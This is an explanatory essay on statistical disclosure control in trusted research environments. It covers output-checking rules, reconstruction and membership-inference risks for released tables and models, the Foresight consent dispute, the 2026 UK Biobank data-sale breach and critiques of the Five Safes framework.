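The simplest test is a minimum number of people behind each figure. Only a minimum of three has a clear statistical justification. If a cell contains two people and the table gives their total income, each can subtract her own income and learn the other's. With three people, each learns only what the other two earn together. Most organisations now require five or ten, which leaves a margin for error and gives some protection against someone comparing tables to work out an individual's data. HBS requires ten. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* gives the same minimum for the data UK LLC holds from long-running population studies. Some organisations set a higher minimum for more sensitive data. In *10 is the safest number that there’s ever been*, Ritchie (2022) finds that ten is common and that five and 20 are also used, and calls choosing the right number an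 unsolved problem.

Even when every group meets a minimum count, readers can sometimes work out one person's data by subtracting one table from another, which is called differencing. Suppose a researcher reports a mean income of £30,000 for 12 people, then leaves one out and reports £28,000 for the other 11. Both groups pass a threshold of ten. But the first group earns 12 × £30,000 = £360,000 and the second earns 11 × £28,000 = £308,000, so the twelfth person must earn £52,000. A researcher can make this possible by accident, for instance by dropping an outlier, and outliers are often the easiest people to recognise. A checker can spot the problem only by comparing the two tables, which is difficult if they arrived months apart or came from different projects.

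Dominance is a problem mainly in data on businesses and incomes, where one contributor can account for most of a total. Take a cell that totals £100m, in which the largest firm has £85m and the second largest £8m. The second firm can subtract its own £8m and conclude that the largest has at most £92m. That estimate is too high by £7m, or 8.2% of the true figure. Under a 10% rule, the cell fails because a competitor can get within 10% of the largest firm's value. In symbols, a cell with total T and two largest values x₁ and x₂ passes if

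(T − x₁ − x₂) / x₁ ≥ 0.10.

If the remaining £7m belonged to 40 small firms, the cell would pass every threshold mentioned above. The published table doesn't show that one firm dominates the cell, so the researcher must give the checker the largest values separately. Ritchie points out that this also makes an attack harder, because the attacker must already know a great deal about the firms. Some data owners don't test for dominance.

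A result can also reveal something about every member of a group, which specialists call class disclosure. If a result shows that every student in a survey had taken cannabis, anyone who knows that a friend took part learns that the friend has taken it, however many students there were. Whether class disclosure matters depends heavily on context. A table showing that no patient over 80 has a living parent also describes everyone in a group, but readers would already have guessed that.

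Researchers use too many kinds of statistics for each to have its own rules, so Ritchie and his colleagues group them by the risks they share. The table gives some of these groups.

| Result | Main risk | What the checker considers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency table, pie chart or histogram | Small counts, differencing, class disclosure | The count in each cell and any similar table already released |
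| Mean or total | The same, plus dominance | The largest contributors as well |
| Maximum or minimum | One person's value, which also sets a limit for everyone else | Whether the value is informative; if so, only withholding it helps |
| Odds ratio | A reader may rebuild the two-by-two table behind it | The counts in that table |
| Survival table | The differences between its rows form a second table | Rounding or added noise, since hiding single cells does little |
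| Regression coefficient | Very little if the model is genuine | Whether it really is a model |

The last row covers much of what researchers publish. The Safe Researcher Training (2025) course teaches them to treat regression coefficients as "low review" and tables as "high review", which means somebody must check the specific numbers.

For a regression, the checker confirms that the residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients, meet the usual minimum of ten. A regression with 12 people and 11 coefficients has only one, and comes close to restating the data. The checker also looks for a saturated model, which has a coefficient for every combination of its categories. With three yes-or-no characteristics, for example, such a model reproduces the means of the eight groups, so the checker should apply the rules for a table of means.

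### Fixed rules or principles

UK LLC treats its threshold as a fixed rule. If a request contains any count below ten, including zero, its reviewers reject it and the researcher must submit it again. *Quantitative Data*, a guide for output checkers, explains that fixed rules give the same answer across time, data sources and teams, and that everyone can see in advance what will pass. Such rules suit statistical offices, which publish the same tables every year. They also take less skill to apply, and researchers can't wear down a checker by arguing.

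But a fixed rule has to use a single number both to protect confidentiality and to permit useful research. If the number is high, the host blocks harmless findings, and if it is low, some revealing findings get out. A strict ban on zeros would block the table about patients over 80 and their parents.

Under principles-based checking, the threshold is a rule of thumb. A researcher can ask for an exception if the result isn't disclosive, the detail matters to her work and she rarely makes such requests. The last two conditions stop her from contesting every cell. Checkers can also demand a higher count, for instance when patients have a rare and recognisable condition. A host that allows exceptions can set a stricter starting threshold than one that doesn't, because a researcher with an important and harmless result can still get it released.

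This approach relies on individual judgement, which usually costs more than routine, but Alves and Ritchie (2020) say in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens* that it was designed to reduce both cost and risk. They add that the little available evidence tends to support this, though both advocate the approach. Critics also worry that checkers may favour some users. Green and colleagues have seen little sign of this, but they think checkers have an incentive to be too cautious. Checkers can expect trouble if they release something revealing, but blocking a harmless table mostly annoys a researcher.

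Most UK TREs now use principles-based checking, according to Green and colleagues, and those with fixed rules make informal exceptions. Fixed rules with informal exceptions are probably the worst choice, because researchers can't tell what would justify an exception or whether their colleagues got one. A host that intends to make exceptions should publish the conditions for them.

### What many safe tables reveal together

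Differencing needs only two tables, but with more tables a reader can sometimes recover the data on everyone in a group. Suppose 11 income totals are published for a group of 11 people, and each total leaves out a different person. Every total covers ten people, so each passes a threshold of ten. Comparing any two totals shows only the difference between two people's incomes. But each person appears in ten of the totals, so adding all 11 and dividing by ten gives the group's total income. The reader can then work out each person's income by subtracting the published total that leaves that person out.

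Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that small errors in the published figures don't prevent this kind of reconstruction. They considered a database of n people, each with a secret value of 0 or 1, such as whether the person has a disease. An attacker can choose any group and ask how many of its members have a 1, and each answer is wrong by at most E. The attacker then searches for a list of zeros and ones that fits every answer to within E, and at least one exists because the true list fits.

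If the attacker has asked about every possible group, any list that fits the published answers to within E is wrong about at most 4E people. The people whose true value is 1 but who have a 0 in the attacker's list form one such group. Its true count is its full size, and its count from the attacker's list is zero. Both are within E of the published answer, so the group can contain at most 2E people. The same limit applies to people whose true value is 0 but who have a 1 in the list. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 50, the attacker gets at least 9,800 right.

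Nobody could ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ groups that 10,000 people form, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that roughly n(log n)² randomly chosen groups are enough to recover nearly all the values in a feasible amount of computing time. This holds as long as the errors grow more slowly than the square root of n, which is 100 for 10,000 people. Protecting everyone against that many questions therefore takes errors large enough to spoil many of the smaller tables.

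A host can't limit what its releases reveal together by checking them one at a time, however careful the checkers are. It can compare each request with its log, release fewer and coarser tables, or add noise. The best-developed way to add noise is differential privacy, which uses random errors of a calculated size so that including or excluding any one person barely changes the published results. Each release uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, so the host can track the total. Bailie, cited by Green and Ritchie, found that differential privacy can solve the output problem but works most efficiently when the host chooses the amount of noise in light of the other four safes.

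The attacker in the theorem is much more powerful than a typical TRE user. Researchers publish tables by age, sex and region rather than for randomly chosen groups, and they have promised not to identify people. But anyone can collect and combine the published results of every project that used the same dataset, and these accumulate for as long as the dataset is in use. A system that answered unlimited queries automatically would be much closer to the conditions of the theorem, so slow human checking probably gives some protection just by limiting how many results get out.

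### Checking with software

Alves and Ritchie borrowed a classification from operations management to decide how checkers should spend their time. According to Ritchie's guide, about 90% of requests are "runners", which are low-risk statistics or tables that plainly meet the rules. Another 9% are "repeaters", familiar results that need some judgement, such as requests for an exception. The last 1% are "strangers", new kinds of output that somebody has to work out a rule for. A computer could handle the runners, leaving people to deal with the rest.

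ACRO, a prototype developed for Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, showed that this was possible. Its programmers needed to treat several tabulation commands in the statistics package Stata as one, which led to the grouping of statistics by shared risk. Its successor, SACRO, began in 2023 with funding from DARE UK, a programme that develops secure research infrastructure. The software identifies a statistic's group and applies the tests for that group. About 70% of the 110 statistics that Ritchie and his colleagues classified need very little checking, because they are hypothesis tests or measures of association such as regression coefficients. Because the software runs where the data is held, it can also do the dominance test without the researcher having to supply the largest values.

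These tools are called semi-automated because a person makes the final decision. Software can show that a cell contains six people, but someone has to decide whether the cell matters enough to justify an exception. The tools also do not check text, so they are less useful to a host that reviews whole papers.

Few hosts have moved away from manual checking. Jefferson and Smith count around 100 secure health data environments in the UK and report that, in a DARE UK survey, the vast majority relied on it. As an easier step, Green and colleagues suggest having researchers submit routine results in one request and difficult ones in another. In 2024 they knew of no organisation that required this.

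### When the result is a trained model

Researchers increasingly want to take out machine-learning models they have trained on the records. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that existing output rules did not handle such requests satisfactorily. A survey of UK TREs by Kavianpour and colleagues, cited in *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025), found a shortage of both tools and understanding. Researchers can already train models inside TREs, but if they can't take them out, other scientists can't reproduce the results.

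A checker can't inspect a model the way she inspects a table, because a large model consists of millions or billions of numbers, none of which belongs to a particular patient. But a model may still have memorised individual records. Some simple models store them outright. A nearest-neighbour model, for instance, predicts by looking up the most similar cases in its training data, so releasing the model means releasing the data. A decision tree sorts people into ever smaller groups, and a group containing a single patient is equivalent to a table cell with a count of one. A minimum group size for trees therefore protects patients in much the same way as a minimum cell count for tables.

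For other models, the usual test is membership inference, an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. Models tend to make more confident predictions about records they were trained on, so an attacker who has someone's details can feed them to the model and check its confidence. To decide what level of confidence is suspicious, the attacker can train similar models on other data and compare their behaviour on records that were and weren't in their training sets. If all the training records came from patients at an HIV clinic, a successful attack reveals the person's diagnosis.

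An attack's average accuracy can be a poor measure of the danger. Suppose that, before any attack, there is a 1% chance that a particular person is in the training set. One attack flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members, so it is right 60% of the time on an even mix of the two. If it flags this person, the chance that she is a member rises to only about 1.5%. Another attack flags 5% of members and one non-member in 10,000. It is right about 52% of the time on an even mix, but if it flags her, the chance that she is a member is about 83%. A host should therefore check how often an attack can establish someone's membership with near certainty, as well as its average accuracy.

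*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes SACRO-ML, a package that runs various simulated attacks on a trained model to measure its disclosure risk before release. The package also supports checks before training, so that researchers can find risky settings before they spend weeks on a model that the host will refuse. The attacks need the training records and comparable records that the model hasn't seen, so the host has to make both available. Even if these attacks fail, someone may invent a better one after the model is released.

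The GRAIMATTER project, also funded through DARE UK, published recommendations for TREs in September 2022. Under them, a researcher who hopes to take a model out should say so when she applies, so that the data owner can consider the release along with the rest of the project. Researchers and checkers both need training in the risks specific to models. The host should steer researchers away from the riskiest model types and settings, test the finished model with simulated attacks, and use legal agreements to bind whoever receives it. In Five Safes terms, GRAIMATTER compensates for a weaker check on outputs with stronger controls on projects and people. That seems sensible for a small model going to a known hospital, but it offers much less protection if the recipient publishes the model, because nobody can then recall it.

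### The dispute over Foresight

Foresight is the largest British test of these questions so far. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment to predict what happens next in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes de-identified data on about 57 million people, with more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The trained model stays inside the environment. According to the team's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), its predictions also stay there, and the data were available only for research related to COVID-19.

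Membership inference would reveal very little if a model were trained on data about almost everyone in England, because an attacker could safely guess that any given person is in the training set. The greater worry is that someone who knows a few events in a patient's history could enter them and have the model fill in the rest. A host would need to test for that directly before releasing the model.

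The dispute began over permission in June 2025, when the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs (RCGP) objected that they hadn't known that GP data collected for COVID-19 research were being used to train an AI model. RCGP (2025) wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data beyond their intended scope. The two bodies' joint IT committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that NHS England said patient privacy was central to the project but agreed to pause it while its data protection officer carried out a review. In a complaint to the Commissioner the following month, medConfidential (2025) alleged that NHS England couldn't show that it had met its own obligations when it decided to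 allow the work.

NHS England's case study refers to rigorous approval processes that involved members of the public. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* counters that the project never went to NHS England's independent data advisory group and that HDR UK, which arranged the researchers' access, in effect approved it. medConfidential says the Commissioner found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, the body legally responsible for the data. The campaign thinks a preprint the Foresight team posted in August 2026 contradicts this, because it directs access requests to an HDR UK address and credits one author with coordinating approvals. This is suggestive at most, since someone can coordinate approvals that another body grants. The lack of independent advice is a stronger criticism. Several other projects using the same data did go to the advisory group after the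 controversy began, and medConfidential says most had to improve their applications.

The two sides also disagree about what the team could properly claim. According to the preprint, as medConfidential quotes it, the researchers had trained several versions of the model and run initial evaluations before the pause, but hadn't yet asked to export any aggregate predictions. The medConfidential campaign's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) asks what the publicity about Foresight's promise was based on if no results had passed an output check. NHS England's case study referred to "significant potential benefits", a claim vague enough to need no figures. But the objection has force, because nobody outside the environment could judge whether the model worked.

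medConfidential would keep large models inside permanently. Researchers could test a model where they built it and release what they learned, such as which patients do better on a certain drug. Other doctors can examine and challenge a finding like that, whereas nobody can fully inspect a huge model for traces of patient data. This would work well for research whose purpose is to discover something. It fits Foresight less well, because the team hopes that clinicians will eventually use the model's predictions, and the hospitals would then have to send patients' details into the secure environment or run a copy of the model outside it.

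medConfidential's 2026 account describes the project as still paused. In February 2026, the government issued new directions that allow research beyond COVID-19 with the GP data collected during the pandemic. But NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) limits this to approved studies whose participants have explicitly consented, or who lack the capacity to consent and whom the study may lawfully include. A model trained on 57 million people who were never asked would not qualify.

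## What the record shows: breaches, delays and benefits

UK Biobank's 500,000 participants all agreed to take part in research, unlike the patients whose records trained Foresight. They joined between 2006 and 2010, gave samples, answered questions about their health and habits, and let UK Biobank follow their health through their medical records. They consented to health research in the public interest by universities and companies anywhere in the world. In April 2026, UK Biobank learned that people in China were offering participants' data for sale online.

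The most detailed account is the Oversight Committee report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June. UK Biobank was largely investigating itself, since all five members of the Oversight Committee already sat on its committees and its general counsel acted as secretary. The members did hire an independent risk expert and publish a summary of the expert's comments.

### From downloads to a platform

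UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012. An institution with an approved project signed a contract, the Material Transfer Agreement, and downloaded de-identified data. It promised to keep the copy secure, not to share it, and to delete it when the project ended, normally after three years. At first, researchers received specific datasets for a question they had set in advance. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data became available, UK Biobank also began approving exploratory projects with much broader datasets, and applications from abroad rose substantially. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had downloaded data.

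Whole genome sequences were too big to send out this way. UK Biobank used £20 million from Wellcome to set up the Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service where researchers could work on the sequences without downloading them. Development began in 2020, and the platform opened to all approved researchers in September 2021. Researchers could still download almost all other data for nearly three more years.

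In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default for all its data. About 3,000 projects that already held copies could keep them until their contracts ran out, the last in April 2027, and some 200 institutions got exemptions from the new rule. UK Biobank marked every data file it supplied on the platform as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they needed to take their results away. Someone could therefore alter a protected file, save it under a new name and download it as if it were a result. The rules forbade this, but the software did not check for it.

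UK Biobank knew about the gap in output checking. In late 2024 it had a Wellcome grant that would partly pay for an automated check, and in 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records would stay off the platform until a check was working. Coded hospital diagnoses were already on the platform. In a notice to suppliers, UK Biobank said it expected to begin buying the system in early 2026, and it began in February. In March, medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a TRE, seemingly without output checking, and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

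UK Biobank had been waiting for automation because it estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. At £50,000 each, they would cost about £4 million a year, or £140 for each of the 28,582 researchers it later emailed about the closure. That is a large annual expense for a charity, but researchers already paid for access, and a fee could have covered some of it.

### The three listings

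On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most advertised help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer individual participants' records.

The listing in the email advertised tabular records on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. UK Biobank's staff posed as buyers and matched the seller's screenshots to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on it had used a colleague's login, exported the data and offered them for sale. A sample from another listing led to Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher said that a temporary employee had reached the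 platform through a registered researcher's account.

The remaining listing advertised code for extracting protein measurements and included a screenshot of participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The project's lead researcher approached the seller, examined the dataset on offer and said it wasn't the one his project had received. UK Biobank's analysts agreed, and matched the dataset to a different project led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how the Beijing project's participant codes got into the advertisement.

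UK Biobank could trace the leak because it gives each project different codes and can compare a leaked file with what it supplied to each one. If every project had received the same codes, the file would have shown only that the data came from UK Biobank. Other data holders would do well to use different codes for each project too.

The committee believes that nobody bought data through the listings, which Alibaba removed. But Xianyu can't transmit data, so sellers deliver files by other means, and removing the listings didn't remove the sellers' copies. At least one seller did give data to a contractor working for UK Biobank. The committee also admits that it relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts, which it had little chance to verify, and that it doesn't know what the sellers wanted or who they were working for. UK Biobank has since begun to review the platform's logs back to mid-2024,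 though these may be incomplete.

### Closure and slow reopening

UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone on 23 April, at the government's request, and stopped analyses in progress. The same day, a minister announced the breach in the UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament* and promised new guidance on the control of research data. In July the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out how the government expects organisations to give approved users access to genomic data.

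Many participants learned of the breach from the news, because UK Biobank didn't start emailing them until 28 April or posting letters until 1 May. The committee found that this delay upset participants more than anything else. By 22 May, 158 people had confirmed that they were withdrawing, about one in 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact, and another 109 hadn't decided. Earlier press reports about researchers in China using the data had led to 166 withdrawals, so the attempted sale doesn't seem to have driven away many more people than those reports did.

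The board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations. UK Biobank is to report incidents to a standing board committee within 24 hours and be able to write to every participant on a single day. It is to commission an outside review of its security, re-examine its whole procedure for granting access, and set up a team to look for misuse. It is also to get downloaded copies deleted, audit the deletions, and put an airlock on the platform. It is to commission research on re-identification, including by AI models, and reconsider how much risk its board will accept.

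UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform back in early May. The committee then said it would stay shut until an output check, probably a manual one, was in place. The reopening plan in *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) instead proposed letting researchers back in phases from September, without allowing them to download any results. Rory Collins, the chief executive, planned to add a manual check with limited capacity later in the year and an automated one by early 2027. This protects the data just as well, because a platform that releases nothing doesn't need an output check, but it prevents researchers from publishing their results until they can download them.

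Early 2027 may also be optimistic for the automated check. The committee's summary gives the same date, but its detailed timetable has the airlock's framework ready in October or November 2026 and the decision-making software ready between April and June 2027.

Reopening also depends on other organisations. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* sets three conditions: outside experts must vouch for the platform's security, the bodies that supply health records must approve, and each project and institution must have met its obligations on training, reporting and deletion. September passed without a reopening. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that on 22 October, six months after the closure, Collins announced that an independent security company was satisfied but that the government and the health-data bodies had not yet given their approval. The University of Manchester's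 *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening".

### Copies on code-sharing sites

Participants' records had appeared in public before the marketplace listings. Scientific journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and many researchers post it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Data kept in the same folder can be uploaded with the code. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* dates UK Biobank's first discovery of such an upload to 2022.

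*Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, an editorial by Rocher and Morley (2026), argued that these leaks were making people less willing to share health data and that UK Biobank had played down the danger. The editorial came out on 14 April, the day of the anonymous email about Xianyu. It drew on a *Guardian* investigation, which found that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices over data on GitHub. One exposed file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 people.

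Rocher later gave a higher figure in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security at UK Biobank*, putting the number of public leaks in the past year in the hundreds. The two figures needn't conflict, because a notice can cover several files and a researcher who removes data when asked never receives a notice. But a count of leaks doesn't measure how many participants each one exposed or in how much detail, and one file with 400,000 people's diagnoses matters more than dozens with a few rows each.

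UK Biobank now searches for such files every day. According to its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, a quick scan first looks for participant codes in every version of every file, because code-sharing sites keep old versions after the owner deletes something. An AI system then reads the project to judge whether real data are exposed, and a person confirms the finding. This should shorten the time a file stays online, but it can't retrieve copies others have already made.

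The risk to participants depends on whether anyone can identify them. UK Biobank says it knows of no case in 14 years in which somebody identified a participant without that person's help. The *Guardian* identified a volunteer who had agreed to cooperate, and Rocher concludes from this that two facts can be enough to pick out the right record. He is right that the method would be just as effective without consent for someone who already knew two such facts about a neighbour. Still, one demonstration can't show how often the method would work, and the committee complains of a lack of hard evidence on the question.

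### Which of the five controls failed

UK Biobank used the Five Safes, and its report has an entry for each one. The table compares what UK Biobank relied on with what happened in the marketplace cases.

| | What UK Biobank relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Review of every application | The data came from approved projects; nobody has shown that their stated aims were false |
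| Safe people | Background checks, sanctions checks and training | In two cases, the person who exported the data had never registered |
| Safe data | Removal of direct identifiers and some revealing details | Sellers offered individual records; UK Biobank knows of nobody identified |
| Safe settings | A contract and, later, the platform | The wrong people logged in, and altered data could leave |
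| Safe outputs | Review of publications | Nobody inspected files before researchers downloaded them |

The last row is the oddest because it relies on published papers, which UK Biobank compares with the approved project and checks for unregistered authors. This may catch a researcher who strays from the agreed topic, but someone who exports half a million records to sell is unlikely to publish a paper using them. "Safe settings" had a similar weakness in the years when researchers downloaded the data, because it meant a promise by their institution to look after it. UK Biobank could therefore address all five Safes while depending on contracts for two of them. Jefferson and Smith conclude that it relied more on researchers' contractual obligations than on technical controls.

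Vetting was never likely to be enough on its own. If only one in 10,000 of those 28,582 researchers lent out a login or misused the data each year, UK Biobank could expect about three incidents a year. In the two cases with an explanation, the people who took the data bypassed the checks on individuals by using logins that registered researchers had shared or failed to protect. UK Biobank has added multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, but this does little when the account's owner is willing to help.

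The committee relies mostly on the output check that UK Biobank still lacks. Once the check is in place, it writes, "the occurrence of the Incident should no longer be possible". For exports like these, that's nearly right. Any checker who opened a file with one row per participant would refuse it, and even a simple program could hold back files with hundreds of thousands of rows. Ritchie concedes in his guide that a determined thief could hide real values inside invented results, but this would be very slow. At 200 numbers to a table, 100 facts about each of 500,000 people would fill 250,000 tables.

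The check alone may not have been enough to prevent the breach, however. The Second Xiangya project had been running for years and also held data it had legitimately downloaded before the policy changed. The committee accepts the hospital's account that the postgraduate took the data from the platform, but if the data came from the older copy, an airlock on the platform would have made no difference.

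The other is the number of old copies. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before August 2024, and around 700 have not confirmed that they deleted theirs after their contracts ended. The GitHub leaks mostly come from copies like these. They involved approved researchers who made mistakes, so better vetting would probably not have prevented many of them. Files on a university's own computers could also be posted online without passing an output check. UK Biobank can demand confirmation of deletion and audit an institution, but it can't prove that no copy survives on a former student's laptop.

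So the lack of an output check best explains how data could leave the platform in bulk, while the reliance on contracts explains the larger and older problem. A new TRE with no history of downloads could prevent most of what happened to UK Biobank by checking outputs from its first day, but even very good output checks can't protect copies that an organisation has already distributed.

### Incidents at environments that check results

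Similar organisations that already check what researchers take out are a useful comparison for UK Biobank. The NIHR BioResource, which also supplies volunteers' data to researchers, shares it in secure environments by default and applies strict controls before approving any release. No British environment that checks its outputs is publicly known to have had records sold on the scale of the Xianyu listings.

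The most prominent dispute at a trusted research environment is about permission for the Foresight project. The model stayed inside NHS England's system, but doctors' organisations objected that they hadn't known about the project. Checking outputs couldn't have addressed that objection, because it happens after the work has been approved. Outsiders brought the issue to light, as they did with the Xianyu listings.

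A TRE with no reported breaches may still have had breaches that nobody detected. UK Biobank already paid a contractor to monitor the internet and the dark web, and its platform provider looked for unusual downloads, but neither noticed the listings. The independent risk expert thought that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the anonymous email.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If a scheme should expect B breaches and would find out about a share d of them, the chance that it hears of none is roughly

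e^(−dB).

Suppose a scheme's operators have heard of no breaches. If they would discover every breach, an expected number of breaches (B) above three is hard to believe, because the chance of hearing of none would then be below 5%. If they would discover only one in ten, B could be as high as 30 before that chance fell below 5%. In a scheme with 1,300 projects, about the size of the UK's under the Digital Economy Act, these limits are roughly one breach per 430 projects and one per 43.

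Output checkers' mistakes probably come to light very rarely. When a checker misses a table that reveals one patient's diagnosis, the table looks like any other, and the patient is unlikely to read the paper. Someone who uses the table to learn a colleague's medical history has good reason to keep quiet. A host that keeps copies of everything it releases could estimate its error rate by having different checkers review a random sample of old releases.

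Comparing hosts by their reported incidents can make careless ones look better than careful ones. UK Biobank now scans code-sharing sites daily and will find leaks it would once have missed, so its count may rise while its security improves, whereas a host that never looks will report nothing. Jefferson and Smith point out that the UK's health data environments have no mandatory common standards, which makes it harder still to tell a careful host from one that doesn't look for leaks.

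### What delay costs researchers

UK Biobank's closure has disrupted the work of researchers who did nothing wrong. Researchers wrote to the charity about missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and milestones on funded projects. Louise Thomas, an imaging researcher at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre in June that work had stopped for doctoral students and postdocs. UK Biobank has also stopped adding data to the platform and expects the next release in the first half of 2027 (*When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026).

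The charity has promised not to charge for storage during the closure and to extend every project by six months. The closure reached six months on 22 October, so the extension does not cover the weeks lost since then. A doctoral student whose funding ends on a fixed date may not be able to use the extension at all.

These delays came from adding a safeguard late and under pressure. Safeguards that work as planned also cause delays, though smaller ones. The Honest Broker Service allows up to 20 working days per check, so a paper that needs three rounds of results, for example because reviewers ask for new tables, could be delayed by 12 weeks. Careful planning reduces this, but researchers cannot anticipate everything a reviewer might ask for.

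Refusals sometimes leave a record, such as the June 2026 minutes in which NHS England's advisers opposed an application, but abandoned projects seldom do. A researcher who looks at the forms, the fee and the likely wait and chooses an easier dataset is not counted in any statistics. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, similarly told the Science Media Centre that unwarranted restrictions delay discoveries and that those losses are rarely visible.

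### What researchers gained, and the case against copies

The research that access produced is easier to count. According to Rocher and Morley, more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used UK Biobank's data and contributed to over 18,000 peer-reviewed publications. Danesh credits this work with important advances in cancer, heart disease, dementia and diabetes. Publications are a crude measure, since a weak paper counts as much as an important one, but few health datasets have been used so widely.

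Most of those researchers, however, worked under the old system, when they could download the data and use whatever software they liked. The total shows how valuable wide access can be, but not that a TRE would have produced as much.

Ben Goldacre's review for the government, *Better, broader, safer* (2022), is the best-known British argument for giving up downloads. Goldacre objected to sending pseudonymised patient records to many separate sites, because patients can still be recognised in them and the sender loses control of each copy. He recommended a small number of shared TREs as the normal way to analyse NHS records, and the government adopted secure environments as its default later that year.

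Goldacre also expected shared environments to produce more research, as his title suggests. A data holder that relies on trusting each recipient has to be slow and selective, but it can admit more people if the system itself limits what they can do. Researchers in a shared environment can also reuse one another's code for cleaning and preparing records, which teams with separate copies of the data tend to rewrite. Goldacre directs the institute that built OpenSAFELY, so he has an interest here, but UK Biobank's 700 unconfirmed deletions are much the kind of problem he predicted. Rocher draws the same lesson and wants investment in systems like OpenSAFELY, which go further than the committee proposes.

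Some research is hard to do in any such system. Thomas develops new ways to extract measurements from medical scans, which means working directly with the images and running models that can take months to train. She says this isn't feasible on UK Biobank's platform and that the work will stop without an exemption. Imaging researchers made the same complaint in 2024, which led to the exemptions. Most exemptions run until the end of 2026, and the committee wants exempt projects' data moved onto the platform. UK Biobank will have to provide the computing power and software these researchers need, let some copies of the data stay outside the platform, or lose some of their research.

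## Judging whether an arrangement is good enough

UK Biobank had an answer to each of the five questions, and the Five Safes sets no standard that any of those answers would have failed. Green and Ritchie illustrate the problem with an invented plan that uses the framework but protects hardly anyone. Its author skips the ethics review because only trusted people will get the data, accepts their word that they will look after it, and leaves the records in full detail because nobody in the office could find anyone they knew in them. Green and Ritchie call the Five Safes "an empty structure, by design", and regard one British public body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" as meaningless.

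Anyone who approves or audits a scheme therefore needs to take the pass mark from another source, and should ideally write it down before seeing the application. Green and Ritchie mention work by Boniface and colleagues on "red lines", which are requirements that apply whatever else the applicant offers. For example, if a holder plans to release data for unrestricted use, the data must be fully anonymised.

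Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, defend the framework but concede that it provides no standards to measure against. They also describe it as a self-assessment, since the organisation that releases the data normally answers the questions about itself. They add that a project of great public value can justify weaker controls elsewhere, although its value doesn't make anyone in the data harder to identify. The final judgement is therefore partly about which benefits are worth a risk, and measuring the risk more precisely wouldn't settle that.

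### The case against the framework

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) criticised the Five Safes in *Not fit for Purpose*, while Australia was preparing to write them into federal law. They argued that the framework has no connection to data holders' existing legal duties. Australian privacy law lets an organisation disclose personal information with the person's consent, for a purpose related to the original one, or under other legal authority. The law stops applying once nobody in the data is "reasonably identifiable", but it gives little guidance on how to reach that point. Culnane and colleagues feared that officials would use the five questions instead of these rules, or add them on top and create a second set of vague tests. South Australia had put the Five Safes into law without having a privacy law for its public sector.

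Groos and van Veen made a related proposal to add "safe law" as a sixth question. Green and Ritchie replied that they would deal with the law under safe projects, and noted that modern data protection laws also weigh several protections together instead of prescribing absolute standards. Safe projects may be the right place for the legal question, but an approver who asks whether a use is appropriate still doesn't know which statute to check. The dispute over Foresight, for example, was about whether NHS England had permission to use the records in that way. Bailie and Gong leave the relation between the framework and the law to future work. The criticism still holds, and an approver needs a separate legal check. The UK scheme has one because the Digital Economy Act sets out the duties and offences.

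Culnane and colleagues also object that the framework gives a data holder no reason to prefer strong technical protection. A holder can call its data safe after removing a few columns or after applying differential privacy, which comes with a mathematical guarantee, and the framework doesn't rank one above the other. In cryptography, by contrast, engineers rate a key by how long it should withstand an attacker of a given strength.

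Green and Ritchie reply that no meaningful measure exists for any of the Five Safes, let alone for all of them together. Software can calculate the risk of disclosure to many decimal places, but the result depends on assumptions about what the attacker knows and wants. Each extra detail the attacker knows raises the risk, even though the data haven't changed. No model can predict whether an approved user will sell what she finds. Bailie and Gong add that differential privacy covers only certain aspects of data and outputs.

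These replies explain why the framework has no scores, but an approver can still insist on the better tool where one exists. UK Biobank relied on contracts when software could have blocked exports, and the five questions did not encourage it to use the software instead. The criticism is therefore partly right, but Culnane and colleagues go too far when they suggest that methods like differential privacy remove the need for the Five Safes, because somebody still has to decide who may work with the unprotected records and why.

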